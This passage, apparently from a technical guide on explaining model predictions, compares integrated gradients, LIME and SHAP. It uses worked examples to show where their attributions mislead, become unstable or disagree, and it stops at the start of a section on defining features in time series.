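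Attribution scores can also add up correctly to the wrong difference in output. In one of these cases, adding a test result to a question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. Achara and colleagues wanted to use the question without the result as the baseline, but it was shorter than the full question, so they had to align and pad it. Padding changed the model's output for the baseline, and the fall of 0.479 became a rise of 0.003. The integrated gradients scores summed to within about 0.00001 of this rise but did not explain the original fall. Comparing the model's outputs for the baseline before and after padding would reveal the problem without computing any attributions.

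An attribution can have the correct sum and still be unfaithful. For the alarm, scores of 0 and 18 add up to the required 18, but so do scores of 1,000 and −982. Sarpong and Commey note that any method that satisfies completeness automatically passes a faithfulness test that only checks the sum.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, compared attributions with known rules. They set the weights of graph neural networks by hand so that each network detects one of 14 patterns of atoms in a molecule. They tried two formulas for the final step, and the networks classified millions of molecules without error with either one. With one formula, integrated gradients ranked the pattern's atoms above all others in every molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns, more than any other method they tested. With the other, which takes a maximum, it did so for only one pattern. They also built a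 network that detects its pattern reliably but for which integrated gradients spreads its scores across the molecule. Completeness holds in all these cases, so checking the completeness gap would not reveal these failures.

The scores can also mislead people about the effect of a small change in a feature. In the saturating example, x = 2 gets a score of 1, but raising x further has no effect. The function x(2 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so x gets a score of 0 at x = 2, although the output there falls steeply as x rises. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for moderately complex models, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting the effect of such changes. They recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. The scores may still correctly divide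 the output's difference from the baseline, but the plain gradient is often a better guide to the effect of a small change.

Small changes to the input can also change the scores a great deal. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a flower and an altered copy, both of which the model classified correctly. Only one of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels was the same in both. The attributions may still be faithful, since the model's gradients may really differ that much between the two pictures, but the result is a reason not to read much into individual pixels.

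### Pixels, words and decision trees

Integrated gradients assumes that the baseline represents an absence of information, that the blends between baseline and input are meaningful inputs, and that the model has usable gradients at those blends.

Images come closest to meeting these assumptions. The usual baseline is a black image, which shows no object, and blending it with a photograph only darkens the photograph. But the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the black feathers of a blackbird get an attribution of zero even if the model relies on them. Lundstrom and his co-authors mention one remedy, which is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline.

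Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions divide up almost the whole prediction. They warn that a near-zero output is not sufficient, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. In a time series, an input value of zero may be an ordinary reading or an impossible one, depending on how the data are scaled. Later sections discuss the baseline and the path for time series.

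A language model receives each token as a number that is only a label, so token 250 is not halfway between "nothing" and token 500. Users therefore apply the method to the embeddings, as the previous section described for Chronos. Sundararajan and colleagues justify their all-zero baseline by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so they treat zero as the limiting case of an unimportant word. The intermediate points remain a weakness because they may be far from the embeddings of real words. Achara and colleagues mention a variant, discretized integrated gradients, that chooses points closer to those embeddings. On/off variables in hospital records raise the same difficulty, since a patient cannot be 40% on a ventilator.

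Integrated gradients does not need a gradient at every point. ReLU, for example, has none at the point where it switches on, but a few such points do not affect an average. Lerma and Lucas prove that completeness holds if there is a limit to how fast the output can change and if gradients exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. They also show that the condition proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, that the model is continuous and has gradients almost everywhere, is not enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a function that rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give a score of 0 where completeness requires 1.

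Common neural networks usually meet these conditions, but there are exceptions. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where x₁ = x₂. If the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ are equal along the whole line from baseline to input. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how it handles ties.

Decision trees fail the completeness check because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a tree returns a risk of 0.1 for heart rates below 100 and 0.6 otherwise. For a patient with a heart rate of 120 and a baseline of 80, the score is 0 although the predicted risk rises by 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5. Adding more steps won't reduce the gap, because the whole change happens at the threshold, where the gradient is undefined.

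## Computing a LIME explanation

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs no gradients, so it can explain the decision tree on which integrated gradients failed. It runs the tree with the patient's heart rate of 120 and again with a replacement value of 80, gets risks of 0.6 and 0.1, and fits a line to the two results. The difference of 0.5 is the score for heart rate. With more features, the input can be altered in many ways, so LIME has to select some of the altered inputs and weight each one.

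### The procedure

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has six steps:

1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text.
2. Draw random masks, where 1 means that a part is present and 0 that it is absent.
3. Turn each mask z′ into an altered input z by keeping the parts marked 1 and deleting or replacing the others.
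4. Run the model on each altered input to get f(z).
5. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance from x.
6. Fit a linear model g that predicts the outputs from the masks, using only a few parts, and read off its coefficients.

Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

L is the weighted squared error of the simple model, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights come from an exponential kernel:

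πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only altered inputs very close to the original affect the fit.

Ribeiro and his co-authors limited the explanation to K parts. They chose the parts with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted the K coefficients by least squares. When the standard software doesn't select features, it uses ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients towards zero. Kernel SHAP, covered in the next section, solves the same kind of regression with different weights.

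### What counts as a part

LIME's assumptions about the structure of the input enter when the user divides it into parts and decides what "absent" means.

| Input | Part | What happens when it is absent | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A distinct word | LIME deletes every occurrence | The model responds sensibly to texts with missing words |
| Image | A superpixel, or patch of similar neighboring pixels | A plain color covers the patch | The patches match what the model uses, and the color carries no information |
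| Table | A column's value lying in a certain range | LIME draws a value from another range | Only the range matters, and columns vary independently |

The parts that LIME scores limit what its explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for the tone, so scores for patches can't explain the prediction. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner et al., 2019) found that the areas LIME marked as relevant also varied strongly with the algorithm used to divide the image into patches.

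Covering a patch may not remove its information. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier assigned a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. When Sokol and Flach covered all but one of the patches, each with its own average color, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it was 9%.

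For tables, LIME by default divides each column into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the data. It picks a range at random for each column and draws a value within it. The mask records only whether the new value is in the same range as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that two inputs in the same ranges therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If one quartile of heart rates runs from 92 to 110, two otherwise identical patients with rates of 95 and 105 get the same scores, even if the model raises an alarm only above 100.

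Garreau and von Luxburg also found that changing the number of ranges can remove a feature from the explanation. Suppose a model's output rises steadily with a feature whose values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the value to explain is 1. The coefficient is then proportional to the average value in the range containing 1 minus the average value in the other ranges. With four ranges, these averages are 2.5 and −0.83, so the coefficient is positive. With five ranges, 1 falls in the middle range and both averages are 0, so the coefficient is zero however strongly the model depends on the feature.

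LIME draws each column separately, so, like Kernel SHAP, it can create unrealistic copies of autocorrelated data. If the columns are a patient's hourly temperatures, for example, an altered copy can jump between fever and normal from one hour to the next. Treating each longer segment as a single feature reduces these jumps, as a later section discusses.

### The alarm with four masks

The alarm from the first section computes x₁x₂² and has readings of 2 and 3. If each reading is a part and "absent" means 0, there are only four masks, so LIME can use them all without sampling noise. The weights below come from the exponential kernel with D² equal to the number of absent readings and σ² of about 1.44, so they halve with each absent reading.

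| Mask | Output | Weight | Fitted value, unweighted | Fitted value, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 18 | 1 | 13.5 | 16 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | ½ | 4.5 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | ½ | 4.5 | 4 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | ¼ | −4.5 | −8 |

Without weights, the best linear model is −4.5 + 9z₁ + 9z₂, so each reading gets a score of 9. With weights, it is −8 + 12z₁ + 12z₂, so each reading gets 12. The alarm is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the kernel. As the weight of incomplete copies shrinks towards zero, both scores rise towards 18, the score that occlusion gives.

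The weighted scores add up to 24, not the 18 that completeness requires. Adding the intercept gives the fitted value at the input, which is 16, still not 18. The unweighted scores do add up to 18, but only because there are two readings. If the alarm multiplied three readings to reach 18, each reading's unweighted score would be 4.5, for a total of 13.5.

LIME gives both readings the same score under either kernel, whereas integrated gradients gave them 6 and 12. LIME only tests each reading kept in full or set to zero, so its scores can't reflect that the formula squares one of them. An alarm that computed 3x₁x₂ would give the same four outputs and the same LIME scores. The two methods agree more closely on simple shape detectors and linear models, where Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, found that a patch's LIME score is close to the sum of its pixels'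 integrated gradients.

### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models they could read directly. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. They also simulated users choosing between two random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy, one of which did worse on new data because it relied more on misleading features. The simulated users picked the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with those from a method that removed words one at a time.

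One classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by using words such as "Posting" from the message headers. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69%). Most of the crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers picked the one that did better on the web pages.

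In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a classifier of wolves and huskies to detect snow, then asked 27 graduate students to judge it. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

These results are good evidence that LIME can reveal crude mistakes. Only the test with known words measured faithfulness directly, and it used simple models with few relevant features. None of the experiments involved a time series.

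### Why repeated runs disagree

*Green LIME* (2025) reports that the most frequent criticism of LIME is that repeated runs on the same input give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weights, but later work found otherwise.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much explanations vary between runs by explaining each prediction 20 times and comparing the top five features with the Jaccard index. This index is the number of features that appear in both of two lists divided by the number that appear in either, so it is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. One of their models was a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly values of 25 variables, with each of the 600 values as a feature.

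| Explained prediction | Features | LIME, 1,000 samples | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast tumor | 30 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Recurrent network, first patient | 600 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, second patient | 600 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

An index of 0.18 means that two runs typically shared one or two of their top five cells. A doctor who ran LIME twice on this patient would get two largely different explanations of the same prediction.

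Zhou and colleagues' remedy, S-LIME, adds samples until the choice of features is reliable. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME tests whether that feature would probably still beat the runner-up on a fresh set of samples. If not, it estimates how many samples are needed and starts again, with a limit of 100,000 for the sepsis network. Zhou and colleagues still warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network, a problem that more samples would not fix.

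The kernel width can cause instability even with many samples. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained image classifications with a width of 0.25, the default for images. In their analysis, D² is the number of absent patches, so a copy that lacks one of 20 patches has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy that lacks half of them about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty overwhelms these weights and pushes the scores towards zero, and what remains of the scores depends on which masks the software drew. The Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. Tan and colleagues got stable results from 200 to 400 samples by drawing nearby masks more often instead of giving distant ones tiny weights.

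The effect of a given width depends on the distance used. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the default for text, which also amounts to a width of 0.25 but uses the cosine distance, based on the angle between masks. With this distance, a text that has lost half its distinct words still has a weight of about 0.5. Changing the width can still reverse a word's attribution. In one of the paper's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and for it above 0.2.

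Image explanations are sometimes more stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and found an average agreement of 0.889 between the rankings of the top ten patches, where 1 is perfect. This score can't be compared with the Jaccard index, but the result shows that users have to test their own setup.

The width also determines whether an explanation describes the model close to one input or over a wider region. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, created data in which a decision tree splits the inputs into six regions, with a different set of features determining the label in each. LIME's default sampling mostly picked out the features that define the regions. When they sampled ten times closer to one input, LIME found the features that mattered in its region. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation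 Should I Choose?*, prove more generally that if a model is too complex for a simple model to match everywhere, an explanation that fits well in one neighborhood must fit badly in another. There is no established way to choose the width. Garreau and von Luxburg favor large values for tabular data because small ones push the scores towards zero.

### Checking by repeated runs

The basic check is to explain the same input about ten times, changing only the random seed, and compare the features, signs and sizes of the scores. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, summarize this comparison as two percentages. One is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The other is how often the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs. They applied both to a model of loan defaults, where ten runs took about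 ten seconds on a laptop. A poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty produced visibly different explanations of the same loan.

If the runs disagree, the user can increase the number of samples and repeat the check. If they agree, it is still worth trying a few other widths, because ten runs can agree on a sign that would flip at a slightly different width. Fixing the random seed makes a result reproducible but only hides the disagreement between runs. Some variants use real records from the data instead of random samples. They give the same answer every time, but Visani and colleagues note that they may approximate the model badly where there are few records.

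### What a poor fit means

Stable scores can describe the model badly. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, treats high stability as a sign that the linear approximation works well. The alarm is a counterexample, because using all four masks gives identical scores on every run, but the linear model predicts −4.5 or −8 when both readings are absent and the true output is 0.

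The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear model explains. It is 0.67 for the unweighted alarm and 0.8 for the weighted one. The unexplained variation comes from the interaction between the readings, which a linear model can't capture with any coefficients. In the image experiments by Tan and colleagues, R² was close to zero at the default width, so the linear model predicted nearly the same output for every altered image. The patches could still be ranked by score, but even the top ones explained almost none of the variation in the model's outputs.

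When R² is low, a user should not present the scores as the reasons for the prediction. Adding samples or widening the kernel helps if the cause is tiny sample weights. If R² stays low, the model probably has interactions or thresholds that a linear model misses, and fewer, larger parts or a more flexible simple model may fit better. The size of the errors also matters, because R² can be low when the outputs barely vary and the errors are negligible.

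A high R² can also be misleading. Han and colleagues point out that LIME software doesn't normally hold back altered inputs for testing, so the linear model may fit noise. With 600 cells and 1,000 masks, an ordinary unweighted regression that uses every cell would reach an R² of about 0.6 on pure noise. The remedy is to draw new masks, run the model on them and calculate R² from those results. Even then, R² measures fit only on the kind of altered input that LIME creates, which for a time series may not resemble real data.

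## Computing SHAP values

LIME gave each of the alarm's readings a score of 9 or 12, depending on the kernel. SHAP's kernel is fixed, because its scores follow a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a payout among the players of a game. The user still has to choose what replaces a missing feature. For most models, the exact calculation takes too many runs of the model, so software can only estimate the scores.

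### Players, coalitions and orders of arrival

In a cooperative game, any group of players can form a coalition S, and a value function v gives the payout v(S) that the coalition would earn. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. When the game is a model's prediction, the players are the input's features. A coalition is a set of features that keep their values, so it carries the same information as a mask, and v(S) is the model's output after replacing all the other features.

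With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The square bracket contains the change in payout when i is added to S. If the features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S are already present when i is added. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in payout from adding i, over all possible orders.

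The alarm x₁x₂² has readings of 2 and 3 and a baseline of (0, 0), so its output is 18 if both readings are present and 0 otherwise. The readings can be added in two orders, and whichever is added last contributes the full 18. Each reading's SHAP value is therefore the average of 0 and 18, which is 9.

An example from Lundberg and Lee shows how much the averaging matters. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the symptom added first raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1. Occlusion would give each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this example and a similar one, and the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME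 or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that people find SHAP's division plausible, but not that the division is faithful.

### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores add up to the model's output minus v(∅), the payout with no features present. This is completeness under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the explained input gets a score of zero.
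- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score does not fall.

They present a theorem that only Shapley values have all three properties, but the theorem also needs symmetry, which means that two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that a method could use one fixed order of arrival instead of averaging over all orders. This method has all three properties, but it would give the alarm's readings scores of 0 and 18. Symmetry rules it out because the two readings add the same amount to every coalition, even though the formula squares only one of them.

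With symmetry added, the theorem determines the scores for any given value function, but not which value function to use. If the alarm's baseline is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the payouts are 1 with no readings, 2 with only x₁, 9 with only x₂ and 18 with both. The Shapley values are then 5 for x₁ and 12 for x₂. If the background sample consists of these two baselines, marginal replacement averages the two sets of scores and gives 7 and 10.5. Conditional replacement can give different scores again, as a later section explains.

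The uniqueness theorem settles how to weight the coalitions, which LIME leaves to the user's choice of kernel. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore go a little too far when they argue that the variety of value functions ends up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". But nobody can interpret a SHAP value without knowing its value function.

### Estimating the scores from outputs alone

Calculating SHAP values exactly for an arbitrary model requires the payouts of all 2ᴹ coalitions. A hospital record with 24 hourly values of 14 variables has 24 × 14 = 336 cells, which gives 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, coalitions. That is far too many to evaluate. Marginal replacement adds more work because each payout is an average over the background records. Grouping the cells into fewer features helps, as the next section discusses. Otherwise, the user has to estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions.

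*Permutation sampling* follows the definition directly. It puts the features in a random order, starts with all of them replaced, restores them one at a time in that order and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for other orders and averages the changes. With one baseline, each order takes 337 runs of the model for the hospital record and gives one estimate for every cell.

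*Kernel SHAP* fits a linear model to the outputs for random masks, like LIME, but without a penalty for complexity. Lundberg and Lee showed that the fit over all masks gives the Shapley values exactly if each mask z has the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|)]

where |z| is the number of features that the mask keeps and C(M, |z|) is the number of masks that keep that many. The weight is infinite for the masks that keep everything or nothing, so the linear model has to match the real model exactly at the input and at the baseline. For the alarm, this forces the two scores to add up to 18. The other two masks both have an output of 0 and a weight of ½, so the best fit is 9 and 9. If the alarm multiplied three readings to reach 18, each would get 6, whereas LIME without weights gave 4.5.

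These weights favor masks that keep very few or very many features. For the hospital record, the masks that keep only one cell or replace only one have about 16% of the total finite weight, although they are a tiny share of all masks. Kernel SHAP draws masks in proportion to their weights. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead draw each number of kept features equally often and correct for this in the regression. Their version had about half the error of the Kernel SHAP implementation in the SHAP library. They also prove that on the order of M log M evaluations are enough for a fit nearly as good as one that uses all 2ᴹ masks. This also limits the average error of the scores, but an individual cell's score can be further off.

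A simple improvement is to pair each mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the mask replaces. The alarm example shows why this might help. One order of arrival gives scores of 0 and 18, but averaging them with the scores from the reverse order gives the correct 9 and 9. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that Shapley values depend only on the differences in payout between coalitions and their complements, and that pairing lets the regression separate these differences from everything else.

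Pairing also makes some more complicated estimators unnecessary. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) reduces the number of evaluations by fitting a model that includes interactions between pairs of features. For 336 cells, this model would have 336 × 337 / 2 = 56,616 parameters. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that Kernel SHAP with paired masks, which doesn't fit interactions, gives exactly the same estimates as the PolySHAP regression with all pairwise interactions.

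The best estimator depends on the number of features and how many of them matter. The survey by Chen and colleagues compared estimators on three boosted-tree models, using TreeSHAP for the exact values. Kernel SHAP with paired masks converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features. With 280 features, the fastest methods estimated each feature's SHAP value separately and used more samples for features whose contributions varied. Chen and colleagues suspected this was because many of the 280 features had almost no effect, so they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset. The methods that estimate each feature separately slowed down the least. A grid of hospital readings may also contain many cells that barely matter.

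Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues made a more recent comparison across eight tasks, in which their new estimator, OddSHAP, had the best average rank. It uses decision trees to find important interactions and then fits only those that can affect the Shapley values. The table shows the mean squared error for their largest task, with 101 features and 11,126 evaluations.

| Estimator | Mean squared error |
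|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 2.7 |
| Musco and Witter's version of Kernel SHAP | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.13 |

The budget was about 100 evaluations per feature, which would mean 33,600 for the hospital record, before multiplying by the number of background records.

Checking that the scores add up is useful for integrated gradients, but it can't show whether these estimates are accurate. Kernel SHAP forces its scores to have the right sum, and permutation sampling gets the right sum from every single order, including the one that gives the alarm 0 and 18. A better check is to compare repeated runs with new masks or orders, as for LIME. Chen and colleagues recommend that any report of SHAP values state how the method removed features, which background data it used, how it estimated the scores and whether the estimates had converged. They warn that a common rule, to stop sampling once every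 score has a small enough standard deviation, can still leave the ranking of the features uncertain.

### TreeSHAP, Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP

*TreeSHAP* avoids the huge number of coalitions because each leaf of a decision tree depends only on the features along the path to it. Suppose a tree returns a risk of 0.6 if heart rate is at least 100 and temperature is at least 38 °C, and 0.1 otherwise. A patient has readings of 120 and 39 °C, and the background record has 80 and 36.8 °C. An altered input reaches the 0.6 leaf only if it keeps both of the patient's readings. TreeSHAP therefore considers only coalitions of these two readings, even if the record has 336 cells. The readings split the 0.5 difference in risk equally, so each gets a score of 0.25. For a forest or a boosted model, TreeSHAP adds up the results from all the trees.

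With a background sample, the running time grows with the size of the trees and the number of records. The path-dependent version takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the tree's depth, which is on the order of 2,304 steps for a tree with 64 leaves and a depth of 6. Chen and colleagues class this version as a biased estimate of the values under conditional replacement, because the share of training data in each branch only roughly reflects how removed features depend on kept ones.

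*Deep SHAP* calculates Shapley values for small components of a neural network, such as a single activation function or a maximum, where exact calculation is easy. It divides each value by the change in the component's input to get a multiplier, then combines the multipliers from the output back to the input, much as the chain rule combines gradients. This is fast, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that Deep SHAP, like DeepLIFT, lacks implementation invariance.

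Deep SHAP's attributions for the alarm depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs. If the network squares x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₁, Deep SHAP gives each reading 9. If it multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₂ again, Deep SHAP's rule first gives 9 to the product x₁x₂ and 9 to x₂. It then splits the product's 9 equally between x₁ and x₂, so x₁ gets 4.5 in total and x₂ gets 13.5. Both networks compute the same function, whose Shapley values are 9 and 9.

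*GradientSHAP* also has a misleading name, because it generally doesn't converge to the Shapley values defined above. For each draw, it picks a background record and a random point on the line between the record and the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the input minus the record. The average over many draws approaches the average of integrated gradients over the background records. If (0, 0) is the only record, the alarm's readings get 6 and 12, as with integrated gradients. The attributions from a single draw don't have to sum to the change in output between the record and the input. For example, the midpoint of the line gives 4.5 and 9, a total of 13.5 instead of 18.

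### Why integrated gradients and SHAP disagree

Han and colleagues describe LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods as versions of one procedure, which fits a linear model to the original model in some neighborhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighborhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. This description doesn't apply to DeepLIFT.

LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features on and off at random and compare the outputs of the model being explained with those of a linear model fitted to it, but they weight the on/off masks differently. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies the whole input by one random factor between 0 and 1, and compares the two models' gradients instead of their outputs. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient at the input by the input's values, is the limiting case as that factor approaches 1.

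| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Inputs used for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 18 | 36 | The immediate surroundings of (2, 3) |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 12 | All points (2α, 3α) from (0, 0) to (2, 3) |
| Occlusion | 18 | 18 | (2, 3), (0, 3) and (2, 0) |
| LIME, weight halved per absent reading | 12 | 12 | All four masks, with most weight on (2, 3) |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 | 9 | All four masks, with an exact fit at (0, 0) and (2, 3) |

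Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP use the same baseline here, and both sets of scores add up to 18. The scores differ because integrated gradients evaluates the alarm at readings between zero and their full values, where the square makes the output respond more strongly to x₂. Kernel SHAP uses only inputs in which each reading is either at its full value or zero, so, like LIME, it would give the same scores for an alarm that computes 3x₁x₂.

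Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same difference geometrically. Shapley values average over paths along the edges of a box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them. The two methods give increasingly similar scores if each feature changes in many small steps instead of all at once. Suppose each of the alarm's readings rises from zero in m equal steps, and the 2m steps happen in random order. The average contribution of x₁ is then 6 + 3/m. This is 9 with one step per reading, 7.5 with two and 6.03 with 100, approaching the integrated gradients score of 6.

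They also identify conditions that distinguish the methods. One is that raising a feature should never lower its score if the function never falls when that feature rises. Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy this condition, but integrated gradients does not. Suppose the output is the smaller of two readings, x₁ and x₂, and the baseline is (0, 0). At (0.5, 1), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.5. At (2, 1), the output has risen to 1, but the score of x₁ has fallen to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller reading along the whole line from the baseline. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

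Integrated gradients has a different advantage in that its scores are proportional to the feature values when a model depends only on their sum. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

The disagreement can be small in practice. Han and colleagues found that integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion gave similar scores for the predictions of a neural network trained on life expectancy data. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed with each other but not with these four. Part of the reason is scale. For a linear model, the first four methods return each weight times the feature's value, while the other two return only the weight.

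When the methods disagree, the choice depends on which altered inputs are meaningful for the model. Wanting to know what each reading contributes by being present or absent is a reason to use Shapley values. Integrated gradients is the better choice if partial readings make more sense than readings that are removed one by one. Neither set of scores shows that the alarm's output comes entirely from the combination of the readings, but a user can measure this with the Shapley interaction index, which Pelegrina and colleagues also use. With two features, the index is the output with both present, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. For the alarm, this is 18, the whole output.

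### What the scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

The neighborhoods in this account are only loosely "local", because for most of these methods they extend to the baseline. This is a problem for users who want to know how the model behaves close to the input. The impossibility result by Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, January 2024) applies to both SHAP and integrated gradients, because both are complete and linear.

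Their theorem concerns a user who uses a feature's score to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether raising the feature slightly would raise the output. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when that is correct, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when that is correct, each in the worst case over the possible models. Tossing a coin instead of using the score gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, and by the theorem, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

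Two models with a single feature show why:

A(x) = x/2

B(x) = 2x − 3 · ReLU(x − 1)

Models A and B both return 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 2, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 2 increases the output of A and decreases the output of B. Any rule that predicts this change from the score gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong for one of them. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features. Adding a suitable function of one feature to a model can change that feature's score to almost any value without changing the model's behavior near the input.

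The theorem assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, as neural networks easily are, and that the baseline lies outside the region the question is about. It then applies to two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would improve a decision, such as a refused loan. The other is checking whether the model responds to a suspicious feature at all near the input.

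The theorem doesn't affect users who want to divide the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the features, since A and B have the same difference. Users can also learn more from the scores if they know the model is simple. For example, with a linear model and a fixed baseline, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. Moving the baseline very close to the input also helps, but the scores then give much the same information as the plain gradient.

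Switching to LIME does not reliably avoid the problem, even though LIME is not complete in general and so the theorem does not apply to it. If LIME replaces x with 0, an unpenalized linear fit passes through the same two points for both models, so the score is again 1 for both.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing a feature and rerunning the model, which can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. To learn whether a slightly higher temperature would raise a patient's sepsis score, a user can raise the temperature by half a degree and run the model once more, whereas Kernel SHAP needs thousands of runs. For a time series, the user still has to decide which readings to change together so that the input resembles the training data.

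## Deciding what counts as one feature in a series, an event record or a graph

A single reading in a time series usually means little on its own, unlike a word such as "headache" or a table column such as age. A temperature of 37.4 °C at 2 p.m. could belong to a rising fever, a falling fever or an ordinary afternoon, and you need the neighboring readings to tell which. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) mentions a tool that let people explore a time-series classifier freely, but non-experts were unable to use this freedom.

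Before applying LIME or SHAP to a series, the user has to decide what counts as one feature. That decision determines the number of scores, what they can show and how many model calls are needed to compute them.

### When no time step carries the answer

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two kinds of vibration, each recorded for 100 time steps. Both are sine waves with an amplitude of 1, but one completes 5 cycles and the other completes 8. Each recording starts at a random point in the cycle, so a reading at any given time step is equally likely to take a particular value in either class. No single reading can therefore distinguish the classes, which differ only in how the readings relate to one another.

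One model for this task measures how strongly the series contains an 8-cycle wave:

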